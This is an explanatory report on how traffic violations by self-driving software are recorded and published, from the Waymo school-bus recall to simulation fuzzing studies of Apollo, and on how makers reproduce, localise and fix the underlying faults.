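# Publishing the traffic violations of self-driving software so that its makers can fix them

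## What is a violation case, and who publishes them?

A violation case is a record of one occasion when self-driving software broke a traffic rule. It describes the situation on the road, what the vehicle did, and which rule it broke. University researchers, school districts, regulators, drivers and the software's makers all publish violation cases, and many of them do so to get the software fixed. The practice resembles an older one in computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program report it to the developer and eventually tell the public.

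### One car and one school bus

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let children off. Its red lights were flashing, and two arms were extended: a stop arm on the left side and, at the front, a crossing arm, which keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. A robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached from a side street on the right with no safety operator aboard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, describes what happened next in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and near the children. It continued down the road along the side with the stop arm, without hitting anyone.

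A violation is an observed act that breaks a traffic law or a stated safety requirement, in this case passing the bus. The fault is the software defect that caused the act, and nobody could see it from the street. Waymo described the fault eleven weeks later in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses and other vehicles with priority. After a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that a car yielding to a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off. One fault can produce many violations. Waymo tied 12 citations to this one, while the school district of Austin, Texas, had 19 violations on film by mid-November. The two may have counted differently, or some of the Austin violations may have had another cause.

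Violations can have other causes. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person at a support centre who advises the software without steering the car. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The report gives no probable cause. A camera on the bus would have recorded much the same violation as in Atlanta. A recorded violation that does not come from a fault in the driving software is a false alarm. The January case looks close to one, though an engineer could fairly object to software that acts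 on a wrong answer while the stop arms are still out.

A vulnerability is a fault that someone can trigger on purpose to cause harm. Waymo's recall report describes ordinary encounters with buses and no attacker, so the word does not fit the school-bus fault on present evidence. It would fit if someone found a way to position a vehicle so that a waiting robotaxi drove into a crossing. Publishing details of a vulnerability can show attackers how to exploit it, and that danger is smaller with an ordinary fault.

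"Incident" is the loosest of these words and covers any road event that someone thought worth recording, whether or not the car broke a rule. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported one from Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits around schools. Unless NHTSA finds that the car broke a rule, the collision is an incident but not a violation.

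### Who is driving, and how the software drives

The Atlanta car ran on an automated driving system, meaning software and sensors that drive a vehicle without a human watching the road. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to the NTSB's summary, a Level 4 system handles all the driving within restricted areas or conditions and brings the car to a safe stop by itself when something fails. A driver assistance system also steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.

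Who is responsible for a violation depends on whether a person is supposed to be supervising the software. If a car on Autopilot passes a school bus, the person at the wheel should have braked, and video from outside the car does not show whether the person or the software was in control. The distinction also affects who learns of the violation. Under an Austin ordinance, the citation is mailed to the registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it receives each ticket. A ticket for a privately owned Tesla would go to the car's owner, and Tesla might never hear of it.

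An automated driving system usually works in a sequence of steps. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a bus with its stop arm out and two children beside it. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control turns these into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

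An error in any part of the chain can cause the same violation. If the software had missed the stop arm, the fault would have been in perception. Waymo instead traced the violation to a change in prediction, which gave the planner a false reason to move. Waymo described a fix meant to stop the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for its flashing lights. That appears to be a repair to planning, the step after prediction. A parent with a phone cannot know where the error arose and does not need to, but the maker has to find out before it can fix the software.

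### Open systems and closed ones

Most academic testing uses Apollo and Autoware, two systems whose source code anyone can download. Apollo comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company, which also runs a robotaxi service under the Apollo name. Autoware began at Nagoya University in Japan, and the non-profit Autoware Foundation now maintains it.

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tested the self-driving software Apollo against Chinese traffic law in a driving simulator. It expressed 24 of the laws as formulas that a computer can check. Each formula served as an oracle, the rule that decides whether a test run passed or failed. A search program then generated new scenarios intended to make Apollo break these laws. A scenario is a description of road, traffic, signals and weather that a simulator can replay. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws.

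In one case from Sun and colleagues, the car had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, waited too long, and then crossed on red. The law allows a car in that position to continue but does not say how soon it must move. An automated check needs a specific limit, so the researchers required the car to be moving within two time steps. Someone at Baidu could reasonably dispute that limit. A published case therefore has to state its oracle, the exact rule used to judge the car, along with what the car did. Otherwise the maker cannot tell whether the software has a defect or the researchers interpreted the law differently.

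Sun and colleagues treated Apollo as a black box, feeding it simulated sensor data and recording its driving, so they did not need to read its code. Because the code is open, they could install the software on their own machines and run the same scene again. But Baidu does not have to run the public code in its robotaxis, so a violation in the public version is only weak evidence about the cars in Wuhan.

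Waymo and Tesla do not release their driving software, and outsiders cannot run it in their own simulators. They can ride in a Waymo car or film it from the pavement, and they can buy a Tesla and drive it. In early 2025, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith took several rides in Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan and Waymo's in San Francisco. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, he warns that a few rides can never show that a system is safe, though they can show that it is unsafe. When Baidu's system needs help, a remote driver takes over the steering, brakes and accelerator from a support centre. Smith could not tell from his seat whether or when this happened, so a passenger who films a Baidu robotaxi breaking a rule may be recording that driver's mistake rather than the software's.

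Companies also update closed software without outside observers noticing. Waymo says that one release introduced the school-bus fault in August 2025 and another removed it in November. A bystander's video does not show which release a car was running.

### The publishers and their usual forms

Researchers publish cases alongside their papers, as scenario files that others can replay, and as issues on open-source projects' bug trackers, where anyone can publicly report defects to the developers. Sun and colleagues also put videos of some of Apollo's violations online. Researchers' cases are the most technically complete that anyone publishes, but their weakness is that the streets and traffic are simulated.

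Public bodies publish camera footage and letters. Austin's school buses carry cameras that capture any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, though the district had not set them up with robotaxis in mind. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. The district went through its footage only after the news from Atlanta, so one published case led to a batch of others. It then wrote to two of Waymo's lawyers. In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district cites the state law and the city ordinance, counts 19 violations, and demands that Waymo keep its cars off the road around the start and end of the school day. The letter is clear and forceful as a legal document, but an engineer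 would use it mainly to find the right moments in Waymo's logs, since only Waymo holds the sensor data.

Regulators publish investigation files. NHTSA's file on the school buses contains its opening summary, the Austin letter, an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)) in which the agency's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school hours and whether it had a software fix, and a formal questionnaire, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It takes little to start such a file. NHTSA's booklet *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls* lists owners' complaints, makers' data, anonymous tips, letters and social media among the agency's sources, sets no minimum number of reports, and explains that any person may petition for an investigation. For Atlanta one media report was enough. The NTSB publishes accounts and recommendations too, but it cannot enforce them,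 as Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

Drivers, bystanders and campaigners mostly publish video, on social media or through a broadcaster. In September 2025, WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car going round a school bus, and NHTSA opened its investigation the next month (Michigan Public, 2025). Drivers can also file complaints with NHTSA, which posts them online without the names. Some volunteers collect cases instead of filming them. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) mention one website that lists deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot and another that tracks automation incidents, and they see such efforts as a response to how little the companies share.

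Makers publish violation cases mainly through recalls. A recall is a maker's formal notice to the regulator, NHTSA, of a safety defect and its remedy, which the maker must provide free. NHTSA considers a defect a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Makers start most recalls themselves, but NHTSA can also order one and defend the order in court. Either way, NHTSA requires a public report that covers the defect, the vehicles involved, the main events behind the decision to recall, the remedy and a schedule.

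A robotaxi recall does not send cars back to a workshop. Waymo filed the school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, after it had finished updating all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. An earlier filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), dates from May 2025 and concerns software older than a November 2024 release. A recall can also come before the repair. In a 2026 recall over cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it was still developing the software remedy. The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to the date of the repair. The school-bus report also contains nothing that an outsider could replay, because Waymo explained the fault in some detail but hardly described the individual violations.

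### What has to happen after publication

Publishing a violation case leads to a lasting repair only if the case reaches the maker, the maker can reproduce it, the maker fixes the fault, and the fix holds on the road. Any of these steps can fail. A conference paper about Apollo may never reach the people at Baidu who maintain the planner. Engineers can't look up an incident from a video without a time or a place. A maker may reproduce the behaviour exactly and decide that it breaks no rule. A repair may also fall short. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's school-bus remedy was adequate, because most of the violations had come after it, while Waymo says that it has received no citations since March.

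Even an unbroken chain of events from publication to repair would not prove that publication caused the repair. Waymo wrote in its recall report that its own field monitoring had detected the first known event, which it dates to the day of the Atlanta violation. It also wrote that its engineers identified the behaviour in October while studying a rise in such events. If that is right, Waymo might have changed the software without the television footage. Publication could still have sped up the repair, or led to a formal recall with a public report instead of a quiet update. Separating these effects requires knowing when the maker learned of each case and from whom, when it changed the software, and when the next violation happened.

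## How are violation cases found, and how many of them are real faults?

The school-bus violations came to light because a person or a camera happened to be there. Researchers who test Apollo and Autoware instead run the software thousands of times in a driving simulator, while a search program looks for scenes in which the software breaks a rule. A single search can find a hundred violations in ten hours, but some are false alarms, and the rest come from a much smaller number of faults.

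### The search loop

The usual method is fuzzing, an old technique for testing programs with large numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong. For an automated driving system, each input is a scenario. Yang, Zhou and Chen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the loop that most of the tools share:

1. The researchers choose a starting scenario, say a left turn across oncoming traffic with two other cars and light rain.
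2. The simulator plays the scenario while the software under test drives one of the cars. It records where everything was, and how fast it was moving, at each moment.
3. An oracle checks the record for violations, and a scoring formula measures how close the car came to one.
4. The search program keeps the scenarios with the most worrying scores, changes them a little, and sends the new versions back to the simulator.

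The loop ends when it reaches its limit on time or rounds, and the program lists the violations. Most tools make the changes in step 4 with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. The algorithm alters one scenario slightly (a pedestrian starts two metres further left, another car drives 5 km/h faster) or combines parts of two scenarios into a new one. After a few rounds, most of the surviving scenarios are difficult.

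Testing automated driving systems in simulation is common and injures nobody. In a survey that Yang and colleagues cite, 87% of the participants tested this way.

### Turning a law into a number

A pass/fail oracle gives the search little guidance, because most runs pass and a car that stops ten metres before a red light gets the same result as one that stops ten centimetres before it. Researchers therefore write the rule so that it also gives the margin by which a run passes or fails.

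Take an invented and simplified red-light rule: whenever the light is red, the distance *d* from the front bumper to the stop line must be greater than zero. In signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, the rule looks like this:

G (red → *d* > 0)

G stands for "always". Suppose that the car is 6.0, 2.5, 0.4 and -0.8 metres from the line at four successive moments, all of them on red. The minus sign means that the bumper is past the line. An "always" rule is only as good as its worst moment, so the margin is the smallest of the four distances:

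margin = min(6.0, 2.5, 0.4, -0.8) = -0.8

A negative margin means a violation, and here the car crossed the line by 0.8 metres. If it had stopped 0.4 metres short of the line, the margin would have been 0.4 and the run would have passed. The search would still rank that run above one where the car stopped three metres short, because a wet road or a slightly later red might push the car over the line.

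Longer rules also reduce each run to a single number. "Eventually" takes the margin at the best moment instead of the worst. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

The invented rule also contains a mistake. If a car crosses the line on green and is still in the junction when the light turns red, its distance is negative on red, so a search using this rule would always report a violation, although the car has done nothing wrong. The rule should also require that the car was still behind the line when the light turned red. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice in a long list of results.

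### LawBreaker

The rule language that Sun and colleagues built for LawBreaker in 2022 describes the road from the driver's point of view. It has variables for the colour of the light ahead, whether a stop line is within a given distance, and whether a pedestrian with priority is in front of the car. The same rule therefore works on any map. With an earlier tool, testers had to identify each traffic light by its number on the map and rewrite the rule for every new scene.

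Sun and colleagues went through 60 rules in China's road traffic regulations that apply to a vehicle. Their language could express 57 of them, but the simulator could test only 24. It had no railway tracks or arrow-shaped traffic lights, and it could not test any of the 12 highway rules. Any such search can find only the violations that its simulator can stage. A simulator without school buses and stop arms would not have revealed the fault in Waymo's software.

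A driver can break most laws in more than one way, and a search that only chases the worst margin may keep finding the easiest one. LawBreaker therefore begins by listing the ways. If a law requires *c* whenever *a* or *b* is true, a car can break it through *a* without *c* or through *b* without *c*. Hesitating at a yellow light, as in the case described earlier, is one way to break that rule, and rushing through with room to stop is another. Sun and colleagues counted 82 such ways for the laws they could test. The program scores each run against every way that it has not yet found, and crosses one off when a run achieves it. (Its scores have the opposite sign to the red-light example, because they measure how fully the car broke the law. With a limit of 80 km/h and a top speed of 85, the score is +5, and zero or more counts as a violation.)

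LawBreaker ran its search in three settings: a T-junction with lights, a road with slow and stationary cars to overtake, and a crossroads. Each search ran 420 scenarios, and the best ones found 27 of the 82 ways to break traffic law. Random scenarios did almost as well. The guided search found on average between 0.75 and 4.75 more ways than they did, depending on the setting and the version of Apollo. Much of LawBreaker's yield seems to have come from checking for traffic violations, which earlier tools hardly did, and less from how it guided the search.

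The 24 laws are individual clauses, and the 14 that Apollo broke belong to eight articles of the regulations. Apollo 6.0 broke all 14, and the older Apollo 5.0 broke 12. The car also had an accident in 173 of the test cases, 96 with version 6.0 and 77 with version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning model in 6.0, which made it drive more aggressively. Both versions faced the same rules in the same settings, so the comparison is fairer than most in this field. But it depends heavily on one setting, the overtaking road, where version 6.0 broke the law in 25 ways on average and 5.0 in about 16. At the crossroads, version 5.0 did slightly worse.

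Some violations mattered much more than others. In one case, Apollo misjudged its distance to a large turning vehicle and accelerated into it. In other cases, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog. But the violations also included cases where the car stood still at a green light or drove in loops and never reached its destination.

Apollo's perception was still under development, so the researchers followed Baidu's advice and gave the software the true positions of all objects. LawBreaker therefore could not find any perception faults. The fault behind each of these violations must lie in a later step, such as prediction or planning, unless the simulator caused the problem.

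### Searching for crashes

An earlier tool looked only for collisions. Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, score each moment by comparing the room a car has with the room it needs:

δ = *d*safe - *d*stop

Here *d*safe is the distance the car can travel before it hits anything, and *d*stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The same calculation applies sideways. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and comfortable braking slows it by 3 metres per second every second. It needs 37.5 metres to stop. With 50 metres of clear road, δ, the difference between the two distances, is 12.5. If another car cuts in and leaves it only 30 metres, δ falls to -7.5. The car can still avoid a crash if it brakes hard, but the scene is worth examining more closely with a search program.

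AV-Fuzzer searches for violations by changing how the other cars speed up, slow down and switch lanes. When it finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and tries many small variations on that scene. When new scenes stop scoring worse for Apollo, it starts again with scenes as different as possible from the ones it has tried.

Li and colleagues' method found 13 scenarios in which a car driven by Apollo crashed. In the same search time, random fuzzing found one and adaptive stress testing found five. They then sorted the 13 crashes by cause into five types, which they matched to categories of software deficiency. The number of types is a much better estimate of the number of faults than the number of crashes. Few studies take this step, since it requires analysing why the crashes happened.

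### Many violations, few kinds

Later tools produce longer lists of violation cases. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo 7.0 with a program called Causal-Fuzzer. They did two ten-hour runs on each of four driving tasks and averaged the two results.

| Driving task | Violations | Distinct combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
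| Following a lane on a straight road | 110 | 11 |
| Changing lanes on a straight road | 67 | 13 |
| Going straight over a junction without lights | 148.5 | 17.5 |
| Turning left at a junction without lights | 68 | 10 |

The last column is an attempt to count crashes without duplicates. Causal-Fuzzer divides the area around the car into 32 zones. At each moment it records which zones contain another vehicle, what the car is doing (accelerating, braking, turning left or right, or holding steady) and whether a collision has happened. A statistical method then estimates which zones and actions led to the collision. Two crashes with the same pattern of links count as one combination.

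On average, a search found 98.4 violations and 12.9 combinations, or between seven and eight violations per combination. The 98.4 is a raw count that includes duplicates, although the paper's abstract gives it as a measure of the "diversity of violations".

Tang and colleagues also ran older tools on the same tasks, and the results show that a tool can find many more violations without finding more kinds of them. DoppelTest, which they limited to collisions between vehicles, found 42.4 violations per search, against 7.5 for random testing, but the two found about the same number of distinct combinations (5.5 and 5.6).

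Combinations don't correspond one to one with faults either. One defect in the planner could cause a crash with a car at the front left in one run and with a car at the rear right in the next, which would count as two combinations. Two different defects could also produce the same combination. The count needs further caution because the statistical method assumes random influences that vary continuously, while the data on zones and actions are all zeros and ones. The figure of 12.9 is therefore best read as a rough count of the kinds of crash.

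Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, report kinds of violation from the outset. Their tool, LEADE, starts from ordinary, crash-free traffic videos. They argue that testers can learn little about driving software from many human crashes, because alcohol, phone use or fatigue caused them. A scene that people handle easily can be harder for the software. In one example, a human driver overtakes a very slow vehicle without trouble, but Apollo treats the vehicle as stationary and plans to go round it. The vehicle keeps creeping forward, so Apollo never completes the manoeuvre, stays stuck behind it for a long time and finally hits it.

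When LEADE finds a violation, it varies the paths of the other road users while keeping their manoeuvres the same, and checks whether the violation recurs. If it recurs under many variations, the software probably has a lasting weakness. A violation that occurs only when a car is in one exact position may be a fluke. Tian and colleagues list 10 types of violation in Apollo, 7 of which existing tools had not found. An engineer at Baidu would find a list of these types, with an example of each, far more useful than a folder of several hundred crashes.

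### False alarms

Removing duplicates does not remove false alarms, and these have several causes.

Sometimes the other driver is to blame. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Apollo passes only if it reaches its destination without touching another vehicle, so any collision is a failure, whoever caused it. In one of their examples, Apollo is between two cars and accelerating to get clear when the car behind makes a bad move and hits it. Causal-Fuzzer estimates who caused each collision from the vehicles' speeds and whether one of them left its lane, but the published totals do not separate collisions by who caused them. Li and colleagues counted a crash against Apollo only if Apollo had failed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead or to give way to a vehicle with priority. That gives a cleaner list but leaves out some useful cases, since a good driver also avoids many crashes that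 would have been someone else's fault.

Other crashes are unavoidable. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 15 metres per second, needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes as hard as a good road allows (8 metres per second every second). If the search program puts an obstacle 10 metres in front of it, no software can stop the car in time. A search that rewards small margins will increasingly produce such scenes unless someone rules them out.

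The formula may also misstate the law by turning permissions into duties. In Sun and colleagues' translation, Chinese law says that vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green, but their formula requires the car to set off promptly if the way is clear. Similarly, the law allows a car to turn right on red if it does not hinder anyone, but the formula requires it to. A car that waits for green before turning right therefore violates the formula but not the clause. Sun and colleagues class waiting at a green light as inefficient driving, not as a danger, but still count it as a broken law in their total of 14.

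Different tools also draw the line in different places. Think again of the car that stopped with its bumper 0.8 metres over the line. Under the invented rule it ran the red light. Yang and colleagues describe a tool, AutoFuzz, that reports a violation only when the rear of the car crosses the line after the light has turned red, so this car would pass. Their comparison contains many such differences:

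- DriveFuzz counts any speed above the limit as speeding, while TM-Fuzzer allows an extra 2 km/h.
- A car counts as stuck after 20 seconds in DriveFuzz, 30 in ScenarioFuzz and 60 in TM-Fuzzer.
- For TM-Fuzzer, a car has reached its destination only if it has also nearly stopped there. Two of the other tools require only that it gets within two metres.

A 25-second wait behind a delivery van is therefore a violation in one tool and normal driving in two others. To compare five of the tools fairly, Yang and colleagues gave them the same starting scenarios and definitions, and ran them for more than 500 hours on three driving systems, including Autoware. They found that the choice of starting scenarios could also change the number of violations. So totals from two papers that used different tools are hardly comparable, even when both papers tested Apollo.

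Finally, the simulator can cause a violation. The simulator and the driving software are separate programs that exchange messages, and a late message can make the car brake late, which looks like bad driving in the record. Sun and colleagues repeated each test case at least three times to make sure that the violation recurred. They also gave the oracle the same information as Apollo received, so that it would not attribute a violation to Apollo based on information Apollo did not yet have. They accept that some of their violations may still come from the simulator.

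Three repeats are a sensible minimum, but they can lead researchers to discard real faults and keep false alarms. A crash that depends on timing and happens in 80% of runs has about an even chance of appearing in all three repeats (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If it is missing from one, the researchers may discard a real but intermittent fault. And if the simulator models the road surface or the brakes incorrectly, the same false alarm will appear however many times they repeat the test.

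*Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Han and Zhou, 2020) describes a method for separating real failures from false alarms. The method first runs Apollo through deliberately unrealistic scenes in which obstacles suddenly appear and disappear. This tests how the software copes with surprises, but it also inevitably produces some unavoidable crashes. The method then filters the results with metamorphic relations, which are statements about how the outcome should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the scene in a known way. Suppose a car hits an obstacle that appeared five metres in front of it. The tester moves the obstacle to 60 metres and runs the scene again. If the car now stops, the first crash was probably unavoidable. If it crashes again, something is wrong with the software. The main advantage of this method is that the tester does not need to know exactly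 how the car should have driven in either scene.

Han and Zhou recorded a "genuine failure rate of 3.7%". They reported some of the failures to the Apollo team, which confirmed them, and a maker's confirmation is better evidence than any filter. However, they do not say in the abstract what the 3.7% is a share of. If it is a share of all test runs, it does not measure how common false alarms were. If it is a share of the failures flagged by the first stage, then 96.3% of those alarms were false. The abstract alone is not enough to establish that 96% of alarms are false. Even if the second reading is correct, the figure would apply to a method that makes obstacles appear suddenly, and searches with realistic traffic should produce a smaller share of false alarms.

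### From the simulator to the road

A violation can be repeatable, clearly illegal and caused by the software, yet never happen outside the simulator. There is some evidence that simulated violations resemble real ones. Of the five types of crash that Li and colleagues found in Apollo, two were similar to self-driving car accidents that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. But the resemblance does not show that the same fault caused both, and the real cars may not have been running Apollo.

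In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) disturbed the camera and lidar data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat with 72 kinds of interference, such as artificial snow, blur and noise. They first applied the interference to recordings of an earlier drive and measured how much the driving software's output changed. Then they applied the kinds their computers could produce fast enough while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars.

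Tests on recordings did not reliably predict how the car would drive on the street. One kind of lidar interference removed measurement points at random and made the software miss about a quarter of the objects it had previously detected in the recordings, but the car still completed its route on the street. Another kind, impulse noise, left about 96% of the detections in the recordings intact, yet the car failed at all three strengths that the researchers tried. They noticed that the software sometimes stopped detecting parked vehicles for a moment, and they suspect that this disrupted the planner. An average over a recording hides such gaps. Similarly, one camera filter barely changed the steering commands in the recordings but led to a collision on the street at its highest strength.

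The study compares tests on recordings with tests in a real car, so its results do not carry over directly to simulators. A recording stays the same whatever the software does, but in a simulator, as on a road, a bad steering command changes what the car meets next. A simulator should therefore catch some failures that recordings miss. The Passat tests do not show how many of a simulator's violations a real car would repeat.

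Someone could check whether a single violation case is a real fault by staging the scene with a real car on a closed track, but this is slow. Lambertenghi and colleagues spent more than 48 hours driving, spread over several months, to test two driving systems on 450 metres of one street. Causal-Fuzzer can produce a hundred new violations overnight, so most of the cases that researchers publish will reach the maker untested on a road.

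## How does a maker turn a published case into a fix?

A violation case describes bad driving, and the maker has to trace it to a few lines of code, a setting or the data behind a trained model. The work usually takes six steps, and most of them need something from the publisher:

1. Reproduce the case. The maker needs the software version, the map, the scenario file and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the simulator's chance choices.
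2. Find the module at fault. The most useful material here is the sensor data or the recorded messages between modules, together with the exact moment of the violation.
3. Change the code, the parameters or the training data. The engineers need the exact rule that the car broke, so that they know what it should have done.
4. Rerun the case. This takes the scenario file again, and the oracle in a form that a computer can run.
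5. Add the case to the regression tests, the scenarios that the maker runs on each new version to check that old faults have not come back. The file has to work in the maker's own simulator.
6. Release the update. The publisher has nothing to supply at this point, but with open software anyone who holds the case can try it on the new version.

Researchers have paid far more attention to finding violations than to debugging the software that causes them. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) found several reviews of testing but no earlier systematic review of debugging. They explain that driving software is harder to debug than ordinary software because each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single test, and its outputs keep changing what the sensors pick up next.

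### Getting the violation to happen again

The same scenario file does not always produce the same drive. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between repeated tests in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, even when the starting conditions were identical. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), many failures of the driving software Apollo did not fully recur with identical inputs, and a main reason was that Apollo itself does not behave the same way each time.

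A random seed solves only part of this problem. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run side by side as sources of variation. The seed does not control, for example, which of two messages arrives first. Reproducing a violation is even harder in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites studies in which testers could not reproduce in one simulator the failures they had found in another. A company with its own simulator must convert a published scenario before running it, and the violation may disappear in the conversion.

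The publisher can help a good deal by stating how often the violation occurred. Suppose it occurred in 4 of 20 runs. An engineer who runs the case five times has about a one in three chance of never seeing the violation (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and may well close the report as a false alarm. An engineer who knows the rate would run it 20 times, which lowers that chance to about 1%. The software's version number also matters, because without it the maker cannot tell a case it has already fixed from one it has failed to reproduce.

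### What each kind of record allows

| Record | What the maker can do with it | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video from outside the car | See the violation and, given a time and place, look up the car's own log | Exact speeds and distances, and everything inside the software |
| Written report | Rebuild the type of situation in a simulator | Exact positions and timing |
| Scenario file | Replay the drive before and after a repair | A guarantee that the violation recurs, especially in another simulator or version |
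| Sensor log with recorded messages | See what each module received and what it produced | Any way to show how repaired software would have driven |

Rebuilding a scene from a written report requires certain facts. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs crashes in CARLA from reports in an NHTSA database, which originate with the police. It checks each report for the crash coordinates, the road layout and the category of path the vehicles were on before the crash. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) also starts from crash reports. Its reconstructions matched the police sketches and summaries in road layout, weather, vehicle placement and type of collision. The pipeline then generated 2,000 random variants of each scenario with the same basic geometry. These variants are a good test of whether software can handle that type of crash, but they cannot show what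 one particular car did because the report does not describe it precisely enough.

A recorded drive gives more detail, though other vehicles are still hard to place. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a drive in CARLA and compared the simulated view with the real one over 3,144 frames. It divided the area where the two views agree by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. The road scored 0.847 and cars scored 0.577, which is roughly the score for two identical outlines when one is shifted sideways by about a quarter of its width. An error of that size hardly matters if the self-driving car ran a red light on an empty road, but it could determine whether the rebuilt scene contains a violation if the car passed too close to a parked van.

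A good case includes both a log, which the maker can use to find the module that went wrong, and a scenario file, which it can use to test the repair. Waymo has its own logs, so a shaky video with an exact time and place may be more useful to it than a careful scenario file for a simulator it doesn't use.

### Finding the module at fault

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use a real crash to show how little outside observation reveals about a failure's cause. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to their account of the NTSB's investigation, the software classified her as a stationary vehicle 5.2 seconds before the collision and as an unknown stationary object 1.5 seconds before. Reclassifying her erased the history of her movement, so the software predicted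 her path wrongly. A video of the crash would not show whether the fault was in perception, which misclassified her, in prediction, or in planning, which may not have been ready for someone crossing away from a junction.

Their tool for Apollo 7.0 settles such questions by testing what would have happened if one module had worked perfectly. The simulator contains every object's current and future positions, so the tool can give Apollo this information in place of the output of perception, prediction or localisation (the module that works out the car's own position). To imitate perfect control, the tool moves the simulated car exactly along the planned path.

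Nobody has a perfect planner, so the tool tests the planner by elimination. It replaces all the other modules with perfect versions at once and reruns the scenario. If the car still breaks the rule, the planner is at fault. If it doesn't, the tool replaces the other modules one at a time until it finds one whose replacement prevents the violation.

The tool then searches for the single output that led to the violation, among the 600 to 1,200 that a module produces in a test of one or two minutes. For a perception fault, it looks for the last moment at which perception could have started working correctly and still prevented the violation. It reruns the drive and switches to perfect perception halfway through. If that prevents the violation, the moment lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. Repeated halving narrows 1,000 outputs to one in about ten reruns. For a planner fault,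 the tool takes the first planned path that breaks the rule. Because no two runs are identical, it matches outputs between runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration instead of by time.

To test the tool, Wan and colleagues needed real faults with known repairs. They started with 9,711 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers had accepted) in Apollo's public code. After filtering these with keywords such as "collision" and "violation" and reading what remained by hand, they could reconstruct only six cases.

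The yield of six from 9,711 pull requests is low partly because most pull requests have nothing to do with bad driving. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined a nearly identical set of 9,708 and counted 338 that repaired a bug within a single file, some of them in documentation or build scripts. The more important reason here, given by Wan and colleagues, is that almost none of the requests explained what the bug was, how to trigger it or what it made the car do. Somebody had understood these faults well enough to repair them, but without a written case, even a research team with long experience of Apollo could rarely make the car misbehave again.

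Two more faults, from an earlier testing tool called PlanFuzz, brought the benchmark to eight. The tool identified the right module and the right output in all eight. It took 17 minutes for the one perception fault and under four for each of the others, while an experienced researcher on the team commonly spends half a day or a day on one recording. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Seven of the eight faults were in planning, so a tool that always picked the planning module would have scored seven. Eight out of eight is also compatible with a true success rate of around 70%. The researchers therefore also planted artificial faults in every module. The tool again found the right module every time, and it identified the exact output for every fault except one in control, where it was off by less than a second.

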